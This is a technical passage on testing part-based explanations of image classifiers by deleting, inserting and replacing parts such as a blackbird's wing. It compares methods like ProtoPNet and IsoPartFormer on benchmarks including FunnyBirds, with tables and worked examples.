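A deletion curve plots the output as parts or pixels are removed cumulatively, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. This tests how parts work together, which removing one part at a time does not. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and plots the output as regions are restored, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better.

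Removing the blackbird's three parts in the explanation's order (wing, head, body) lowers the probability of "Brewer's blackbird" from 98% to 33%, then raises it to 45% and finally to 50%, where no evidence remains. The average height of this curve is 0.51, compared with a mean of 0.71 over all six possible orders, so the explanation's order has a deletion gain of 20 percentage points over a random one. Swapping the head and body in this order gives the same area, because each leaves a margin of −0.2 when it is the only part left. The deletion gain therefore reflects that the explanation ranks the wing first, but does not test how it orders the other two parts.

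Tests that remove pixels use much smaller steps. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on 500 images that replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with those from a heavily blurred copy of the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that curves from different models are not directly comparable if the models assign confidence differently, and normalises the areas under the curves to allow for this.

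Tomczyk and colleagues used curves for both parts and pixels on 200 bird photographs. The table gives the gain over a random order for the part curves, and the area as a percentage of the model's confidence in the original image for the pixel curves.

| | Rank correlation | Part deletion gain | Part insertion gain | Pixel deletion (lower is better) | Pixel insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
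| ProtoPNet | 0.17 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 48.1 | 82.3 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 86.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.23 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 78.6 |
| SOP | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16.1 | 93.8 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.94 | 15.7 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 86.2 |

PDiscoFormer and IsoPartFormer have almost identical pixel scores, although their rank correlations are 0.34 and 0.94. SOP has the best insertion score and the worst rank correlation. An explanation can get a good pixel curve just by ranking the bird above the background, so the curve is weak evidence that the contributions of individual parts are right.

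IsoPartFormer's lead in the part curves also depends on how parts are removed. Its gains are 15.7 and 16.7 when patches are dropped, but 9.2 and 9.5 when pixels are replaced, below PDiscoFormer's 12.0 and 10.4. It still leads in rank correlation when pixels are replaced, at 0.90 against 0.34.

The choice of fill can determine which explanation method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 heat map methods on the same network using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the fill. They also proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Take a score of 3x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. If the fill is zero, x₂ matters more, because replacing it lowers the score by 10, compared with 3 for x₁. If the fill is noise that shifts either input by the same amount, x₁ matters more,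 because the shift changes the score three times as much through x₁. Each fill favours explanation methods that compare the inputs in the same way.

The insertion test gave a more consistent ranking across 11 fills, but Picard and colleagues do not consider it more trustworthy. An insertion curve starts with an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still very different, to the network, from a natural photograph. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from fairly natural images. The insertion test may therefore favor whichever explanation makes the image look natural soonest.

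### Randomising the model

An explanation that does not depend on the model can still look sensible, for example by tracing the outline of the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test for this. The evaluator replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. The evaluator can randomise the layers all at once, cumulatively or individually. A companion test compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels.

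According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods failed because they did not depend on the model's weights or training data. One was guided backpropagation, which traces a class score back to the pixels while discarding negative signals. The other combined guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran the weight test on IsoPartFormer's contributions to the margin. Randomising the class prototypes reduced the rank correlation with the original contributions from 1 to 0 and accuracy on birds from 92.0% to 1.5%. Randomising the fine-tuned blocks as well left the correlation at −0.05. The results for aircraft were similar.

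A method can pass this test and still credit the wrong parts. The toy classifier that mixed evidence from the head and wing would pass because its terms depend on its weights. The result can also depend on the task, so a failure may reflect the task as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided and ordinary backpropagation passed this version.

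### FunnyBirds

The problem of fills disappears if an image can still look natural without the part. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) achieves this with computer-generated cartoon birds. Each bird has a neutral body with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species has a different combination of parts, drawn from 26 designs. The software can redraw the same scene without the beak, leaving the body and background in place.

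A bird without a beak would still be unlike the training data of a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five parts at random from half of the training images. They labelled each incomplete bird with every species that has all the remaining parts.

Their single-deletion score compares an explanation's ranking of the five parts with the measured drops in the class score. It rescales the average rank correlation so that it runs from 0 to 1:

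SD = ½ + ½ × (mean rank correlation)

A score of 0.5 means no relation, and a lower score means that the explanation tends to reverse the order. Two further checks test whether keeping only the parts marked as important preserves the prediction, and whether deleting all of them changes it. An explanation could pass both checks by marking every part, so another score penalises it for marking parts whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

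Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The best single-deletion score was 0.79, a correlation of only 0.58. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on one convolutional network (VGG16) and 0.55 on another (ResNet-50), so a good score on one model does not guarantee a good score on another. ProtoPNet had the lowest score, 0.24 (a correlation of −0.52), although it scored 0.91 and 0.92 on the two checks of important parts.

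This result depended on how the evaluators turned ProtoPNet's explanation into one number per part. They filled each prototype's bounding box with the prototype's similarity multiplied by its weight, added up the boxes and summed the values inside each part. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected that a box only roughly summarizes the similarity map. In one example, a box covered nearly the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, although the map gave them none. They reported that replacing the boxes with similarity maps raised the single-deletion score from 0.24 to 0.73.

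Most of that rise came from an error in the published FunnyBirds code, as Opłatek and colleagues explain in a later correction. They had written their own version of the experiment and trained their own models before that code was available. Once they fixed the error, the original model scored far better even with boxes.

| ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds | Boxes, code with error | Boxes, corrected code | Similarity maps, corrected code |
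|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Keeping important parts preserves the prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deleting important parts changes the prediction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Avoids marking unimportant parts | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing the display accounts for the increase from 0.75 to 0.83, or from 0.50 to 0.66 as a correlation. The improvement is real but much smaller than first reported. Results on the two checks of important parts moved in the opposite direction, because boxes mark more of the bird. The corrected figures also remove the main evidence that ProtoPNet ranks parts worse than other methods.

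ProtoPNet's classification accuracy was 94% in all three columns, and changing the display does not change how removing a wing affects the output. The single-deletion score depends on the model, its display, the method for converting the display into numbers for parts, and the code that implements the method, so a low score alone does not show that the model is the cause. ProtoPNet's class score uses only the largest similarity for each prototype, not the whole similarity map. Summing a map over a part also favours large parts. A wing of 400 pixels with a value of 1 each gets a total of 400, while an eye of 20 pixels with a value of 5 each gets 100. An evaluator would test the model's explanation by comparing the removal effects with the weighted maximum similarities, and would test the boxes or maps separately.

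Researchers still use FunnyBirds to compare prototype models, as in *ProtoQuant* (2026). Its birds are much simpler than real ones, and the single-deletion score assumes that each part can be assigned an importance separately. FunnyBirds is most useful as a controlled test alongside a test on photographs.

### Signs that a removal test has gone wrong

An unnatural input can change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing part. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a convolutional network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after someone masked scattered squares, apparently because it responded to the pattern of the masks. A switch to an unrelated class is the clearest sign of this problem. A result that depends on the fill is another sign, so it helps to repeat the test with at least two fills. The evaluator can also classify an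 image made only of fill, which should favour no class. Picard and colleagues found that the network confidently predicted a class for most of the fills they tested this way.

Inpainting, which uses a generative model to paint over the gap, did not solve the problem in their tests. Fills that removed more information also made the images look less natural. They propose generating a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but the fill then depends on the model being tested. Inpainting also risks replacing a removed wing with another realistic wing.

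When parts are redundant, removing one has little effect on the score, but removing them all has a large one. In the earlier car example, covering the front tyre lowered the score by only 0.1. Covering only the rear tyre would change nothing, but covering both would lower the score by 4.0 if no other region matched. An evaluator who removed only one part at a time would conclude that tyres hardly matter. Removing pairs of parts, or all the parts that match the same prototype, would reveal the mistake.

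A related pattern appears when a model has more evidence than it needs. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) deleted prototypes from PIP-Net's calculation instead of from the photograph, starting with those that had the highest presence score multiplied by weight. On birds, deleting the top prototype reduced accuracy by 5%, and deleting the top five reduced it by 93%. These must be relative losses, because the model's original accuracy was 85.0%. PIP-Net adds up its evidence, so deleting one prototype did not increase the contribution of any other. The remaining evidence was enough to keep most predictions unchanged, which is a reason to record margins as well as accuracy. When they ranked the prototypes by presence score alone, deleting the top one reduced accuracy by only 0.01%. A display therefore has to include the weights in its ranking for readers to find the prototypes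 that matter.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) handles redundancy another way, by removing the least important regions first. If the explanation is right, the model should keep performing well for as long as possible. Changing the order of removal can reverse which of two explanations is judged better. Suppose a classifier gives a car a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.94 without the front tyre and to 0.70 without the grille. It is 0.90 with only the front tyre and 0.50 with only the grille. The tyre better explains what suffices for the prediction, and the grille better explains what the prediction depends on. These are two of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues show can disagree.

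When the crop moves, parts that nobody edited can change. In IsoPartFormer, removing the wing cannot alter the head's own term while the partition stays fixed, so any change in that term means that the crop or the outlines have shifted. Recording the crop's position before and after each edit shows whether the crop moved. The evaluator can then hold one step constant at a time. When Tomczyk and colleagues kept the original crop in their background-replacement test but recomputed the outlines, 9.5% of predictions changed, compared with 21.5% when they recomputed everything. Filling the background with its mean colour changed only 1.5% of predictions, even with everything recomputed, so it was mainly the new scenery that affected how the system located the bird.

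## Testing an unmatched part by replacing it

The claim "this wing does not match" implies that a plain wing should fit the class "red-winged blackbird" poorly and a wing with a red shoulder patch should fit it well. Removing the plain wing removes the penalty for the poor match but does not add a good match. To test the whole claim, an evaluator has to replace the plain wing with a matching one.

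### Removing and replacing the blackbird's wing

In the IsoPartFormer example, the plain wing's terms were −4.2 for "red-winged blackbird" and −0.6 for "Brewer's blackbird". Suppose a replacement wing with a red shoulder patch has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the red-winged blackbird's wing prototype and 0.30 with the Brewer's blackbird's. With a scale of 20 and the wing's weight fixed at 0.3, its terms are 20 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.3 for "red-winged blackbird" and 20 × 0.3 × (0.30 − 1) = −4.2 for "Brewer's blackbird". The calculation again leaves out the pair terms, and the head and body weights also stay fixed.

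| | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird | Probability of "red-winged blackbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wing | −5.6 | −2.4 | 4% |
| Wing removed | −1.4 | −1.8 | 60% |
| Red-shouldered wing | −1.7 | −6.0 | 99% |

Removing the wing raises both scores, because every term is a penalty. The prediction flips narrowly to "red-winged blackbird", and only because the head and body fit that species slightly better. If they had fitted "Brewer's blackbird" slightly better, removing the wing would not have changed the prediction.

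The replacement gives a much clearer result, moving the margin from −3.2 to +4.3 in favour of "red-winged blackbird". The score for that class alone would not show this effect. That score is 0.3 lower with a nearly perfect wing than with no wing at all, since a perfect match contributes zero.

Removal can also fail to reveal a faulty prototype. Suppose that a badly trained model's wing prototype for "red-winged blackbird" never had a cosine above 0.30 with any real wing. For the plain-winged bird, the scores before and after removal would be the same as those in the table. Replacing the wing with a red-shouldered one would reveal the fault, because the score for "red-winged blackbird" would stay at −5.6. The prediction would still change, because the score for "Brewer's blackbird" would fall to −6.0. The evaluator therefore has to check the wing's own terms as well as the predicted species.

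*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives an example from a real network, which classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Erasing the road from the network's internal representation did not change the predicted class, but replacing the road with a building changed it to an outdoor apartment building, with 22% confidence. In a second test on the same photograph, removing a concept again left the class unchanged, but adding another changed it to a runway, with 57% confidence.

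### Matching the edit to the kind of evidence

Replacing a part suits models that penalise poor matches, but other kinds of negative evidence need different edits. Before each edit, the evaluator should write down the expected direction and size of the change, because almost any change can look like confirmation afterwards. The table uses the numbers from the earlier blackbird examples.

| How the model counts the evidence | Edit | Expected change |
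|---|---|---|
| A feature of another class has a negative weight (ProtoPNet) | Cover the plain wing | "Red-winged" rises by 1.5 |
| The class requires a feature to be absent (Classification-by-Components) | Insert a red shoulder patch | "Brewer's" falls by 0.20 |
| A visible part matches poorly (IsoPartFormer) | Replace the plain wing with a red-shouldered one | "Red-winged" rises by 3.9 and "Brewer's" falls by 3.6 |
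| Only matches can add (PIP-Net) | Add the missing red patch | "Red-winged" rises by 6.8 |

In the ProtoPNet example, the plain wing's resemblance to a Brewer's blackbird's wing lowered the "red-winged blackbird" score by 2.0 at the starting weight of −0.5. Covering the wing restores the 2.0 but also removes the 0.5 that the wing added by weakly matching the red-winged prototype, so the score rises by 1.5. If training had shrunk the weight to −0.01, covering the wing would restore only 0.04, and the score would fall by 0.46. The prediction therefore has to use the trained weights. It also holds only if no other region matches either prototype once the wing is covered.

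For Classification-by-Components, the expected change follows from the formula that Saralajew and colleagues give for the revised model. If an edit changes the detection of a component by Δd, the class's output changes by

Δp = (2r − 1) · b · Δd

where r is the probability that the class requires the component and b is the component's share of the budget. "Brewer's blackbird" had r = 0.1 and b = 0.3 for the red patch. If inserting the patch raises its detection from 0.05 to 0.9, the output changes by −0.8 × 0.3 × 0.85, or about −0.20. Covering the plain wing should have no effect through this component, because the model detects no red patch in either case.

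The same insertion tests a ProtoTree. If the patch reduces the distance at the second fork from 2.0 to 0.2, the weight of the "red-winged blackbird" leaf should rise from 0.11 to 0.67, and the weight of the "Brewer's blackbird" leaf should fall from 0.71 to 0.15.

In PIP-Net, the red patch had a weight of 8 for "red-winged blackbird". Raising its presence score from 0.05 to 0.9 should add 6.8 to that class and nothing to "Brewer's blackbird". Covering the wing instead could only lower the score for "red-winged blackbird", by up to 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the plain wing had supported that species. A real PIP-Net also applies a softmax across prototypes at each location, so a new red patch would lower the presence score of "plain dark wing" there. "Brewer's blackbird" would then lose points if it had a weight on that prototype.

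### Replacement tests on IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a test image with the same part from an image of another class. They made this change in the part's own term and in every pair term that included the part, then checked which class each term favoured most.

On six fine-grained datasets, the new part's term favoured the donor's class in between 57% (dog breeds) and 80% (cats and dogs) of cases. For birds, it did so in 67% of cases, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species. The term favoured the original class in at most 0.5% of cases, so in most of the remaining cases it favoured a third class. No other part's term changed by more than 0.044. The pair terms still favoured the original class in 35–44% of cases, as expected, since half of each pair was unchanged.

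The prediction for the whole image changed in only 9–19% of these cases. In a more demanding test on 60 correctly classified birds, each replacement came from the species the model ranked second. Replacing a single part changed the prediction to that species in 14% of cases, while removing a single part changed the prediction in only 2%. The breast and belly had the most influence, with a success rate of 60%.

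Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced parts one after another, in order of their contributions. This changed the prediction to the second choice for 97% of the birds, after an average of 1.4 parts. The first part was enough for 37 of the 60 birds (62%). The rate for single parts in general was 14%, which suggests that the explanation's ranking is a useful guide to which part to replace.

A low rate of changed predictions does not count against an explanation that predicts few changes. In the blackbird example, the new wing moves the margin by 7.5. If "red-winged blackbird" had trailed by 10, the explanation would correctly predict no change. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore compared predicted and actual results for 1,040 replacements on 200 birds, using only the part terms. To predict each result, they replaced the old part's term in the original explanation with the new part's term from the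 donor's photograph. They also tested the same edits on the full-attention version of the model.

| | Isolated parts | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| New part favours the donor's species | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| New part favours the original species | 3.1% | 86.3% |
| Prediction changes to the donor's species | 17.2% | 5.7% |
| Average change in the other parts' terms | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Explanation predicts the new decision | 100.0% | 84.4% |
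| Explanation identifies the most effective part to replace | 100.0% | 58.1% |

The 100% result follows from the design, because the score is a sum of separate terms and the edit changes only one of them. It confirms that the software implements the equations correctly. The 64.7% result is more informative about the evidence, because the design does not ensure that a donor's part will favour the donor's species.

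With full attention, the network encodes the new part together with the rest of the original bird, and the part then usually favours the original species. The 84.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because this version changed its prediction to the donor's species in only 5.7% of edits. If changes to a third species were rare, always guessing "no change" would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for the isolated version.

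In one published example, a real counterpart of the constructed blackbird, the ten-part version of the model reclassified a Brewer's blackbird as a red-winged blackbird after the bird received a red-winged blackbird's wing, including the red shoulder patch. In another, the same version reclassified an orchard oriole as a Baltimore oriole after it received a Baltimore oriole's orange tail and feet.

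In these tests, IsoPartFormer exchanges tokens inside the network rather than pixels. The edited pictures, which show a red-shouldered wing pasted onto a Brewer's blackbird, only illustrate the exchange, so a visible seam can't explain the result. However, the complete system might classify the pasted picture differently, because the edit could change the crop and the partition. Tomczyk and colleagues also chose species that differ in one visible part and donors in a similar pose. Their examples show that one part can decide the species, but the 14% is a better guide to how often it does.

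### Inserting a feature that should be absent

In their study of missing features, Hesse and colleagues pasted patches into ImageNet photographs and found that some patches strongly suppressed units inside a network. A further experiment tested whether this suppression can change a prediction:

1. They took every validation photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and found the unit in its second-to-last layer that mattered most for the prediction.
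2. They pasted the eight patches that activated this unit least around the border of the photograph.
3. As a control, they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

The prediction changed for 84% of photographs with the suppressing patches and 8% with the random ones. A patch from another class can also add evidence for that class, so these changes may not all be due to the absence of features. Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the test without letting any unit's activation rise above its original level, and the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Suppression alone does change some predictions, but most of the 84% depended on activations that the patches increased. Hesse and colleagues consider the second result a conservative estimate, because they chose the patches to suppress only one unit per photograph.

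If inserting a red shoulder patch changes the prediction from "Brewer's blackbird" to "red-winged blackbird", the patch may likewise have suppressed the first class, supported the second, or done both. In a model with readable terms, the evaluator can record the two effects separately. In other networks, a restriction like the one Hesse and colleagues used can separate suppression from added support.

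Hesse and colleagues also object to explanations based on swapping regions, because a swap deletes one feature and adds another. If exchanging a plain wing for a red-shouldered one changes the prediction, the prediction may have depended on the plain feathers, the absence of red, or both. Testing separate edits can narrow this down. Covering the plain wing hides the feathers without adding red, while a small red patch adds red but leaves most of the feathers visible.

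Neither edit is perfectly controlled in a photograph, since filling a gap may add a new feature and inserting a part covers something. Hesse and colleagues had more control in their artificial tests. When they added a green pixel to an image of the "no green pixel" class, or a coloured patch to a photograph of a malignant skin lesion, strong negative attributions for the image's own class appeared, whereas the original images had almost none.

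### Searching for a swap that changes the decision

The tests so far start with an explanation and check its prediction. An older approach searches for a swap that changes the decision and presents that swap as the explanation. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, divided a convolutional network into a first stage f, which turns an image into a grid of cells, and a second stage that turns the cells into class probabilities. For an image I and a donor image I′ of another class, the edited grid is

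f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is 1 for each cell to be replaced and 0 for the others, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and P rearranges the donor's cells so that any of them can fill any position. A 7 by 7 grid allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements. The search tries all of them, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the donor's class, and repeats until the prediction changes.

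In one example, the network had mistaken a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on the blackbird's wing was hard to see. When Goyal and colleagues searched for a change that would move the prediction towards the correct species, their method copied the red spot from another photograph. As with IsoPartFormer, the exchange took place inside the network, and the composite picture only illustrates it.

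Changing a prediction took an average of 5.3 replacements when the donor species had similar attributes and 7.4 when it was chosen at random. The best single replacement was in the same position in 78% of comparisons between donor photographs of one species, but in only 42% of comparisons between donor species. The choice of donor species therefore affects the explanation more than the choice of photograph.

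The search often replaced a cell with one showing a different part. It matched the same labelled body point, such as the crown or a wing, in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, it replaced a bird's head with the donor's long legs, which Goyal and colleagues suggest may have been a way to turn the bird around. Such a swap can change the prediction without testing any claim about the head.

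*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) added a preference for replacing a part with the same kind of part. A separate network, trained without part labels, estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part, and the search combines this estimate with the gain in probability. The search can also choose cells from several donor photographs, because the object in a single photograph may have an unsuitable pose or size, or a hidden part. The table shows the effect of each change on bird photographs.

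| | Same body point in both birds | Replacements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With a preference for the same part | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several donors | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both, in the final method | 35.3% | 3.9 |

With one donor, preferring matching parts raised the number of replacements from 5.5 to 6.8, so some of the original method's efficiency came from exchanging unlike parts. Even the final method matched the same body point in only about a third of cases.

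Both groups call their explanations faithful by design because the explanations use the classifier's own output. The output changes as reported, but this does not show that the named part caused the change. In the VGG-16 network that both groups used for birds, a cell over the donor's wing can also carry information from the donor's head. A search also returns only the edits that succeeded. To test a part-based explanation, the evaluator has to choose the part and the donors in advance and count the failures too.

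### Ruling out pose, lighting and seams

Suppose an evaluator pastes a red-shouldered wing into the photograph itself. The new wing may be at a different angle, in brighter light or in sharper focus, and its edge may leave a visible seam. Any of these differences could change the scores.

The most useful control is a donor from the bird's own class. Suppose that pasting in a plain wing from another Brewer's blackbird raises the margin of "red-winged blackbird" by 0.8, although the new wing fits each species as well as the original did. This rise measures the disturbance from editing. If the red-shouldered wing raises the margin by 7.5, subtracting 0.8 leaves about 6.7 for the difference between the two kinds of wing. The subtraction assumes that both edits disturb the image equally, so the evaluator should use several donors of each kind and compare the spread of results.

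Other controls target particular causes:

| Possible cause | Control edit | Expected result if the red patch is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The seam | Cut out the bird's own wing and paste it back | Almost no change |
| Pose, size or lighting | Use several donors of each species in similar poses | The same direction of change with most red-shouldered wings |
| Another feature of the wing | Use a red-winged blackbird's wing with the patch hidden | Little change |
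| Red anywhere in the image | Paste the red patch onto the background | Little change |

The last control matters most for models such as ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, which take the best match from anywhere in the image. If a red patch on a branch has the same effect as one on the shoulder, the model responds to the colour but not to its place on the wing. The reverse edit, giving a red-winged blackbird a plain wing, is also worth making and should lower that species' margin.

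*Inference Dynamics* (2026) applies similar controls to backgrounds. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and replaces each background with one of the opposite kind. The bird's position, size, appearance and outline stay the same. The new background comes from the same data split (training, validation or test) and is chosen without regard to the bird's class. Because every Waterbirds image is already a composite, both the original and the edited image have a pasted border around the bird. An evaluator can do the same with wings by comparing two pasted images, one with a plain wing and one with a red-shouldered wing, rather than comparing either with the untouched photograph.

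Image generators can change a part without pasting. *SUB* (2025) uses synthetic pictures of birds with one substituted attribute, such as a downy woodpecker with a red breast. A generator may fail to add the attribute or may change the rest of the bird, so people checked that the attribute was present and that the bird still looked like the intended species. A test of the blackbird would need both checks, because a generator prompted for a red shoulder patch might also alter the beak or the body.

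*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) restricts the change to a region chosen in advance, which a generative model then repaints. The rest of the bird stays the same, but the classifier under test guides the repainting towards a different prediction. The result can show what change within the wing would alter the decision. It is weaker evidence that a real red-winged blackbird's wing would alter it, because the generator may paint a wing that changes the prediction but belongs to no species. Donor wings from photographs avoid this problem, and *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) notes that they are readily available in existing datasets.
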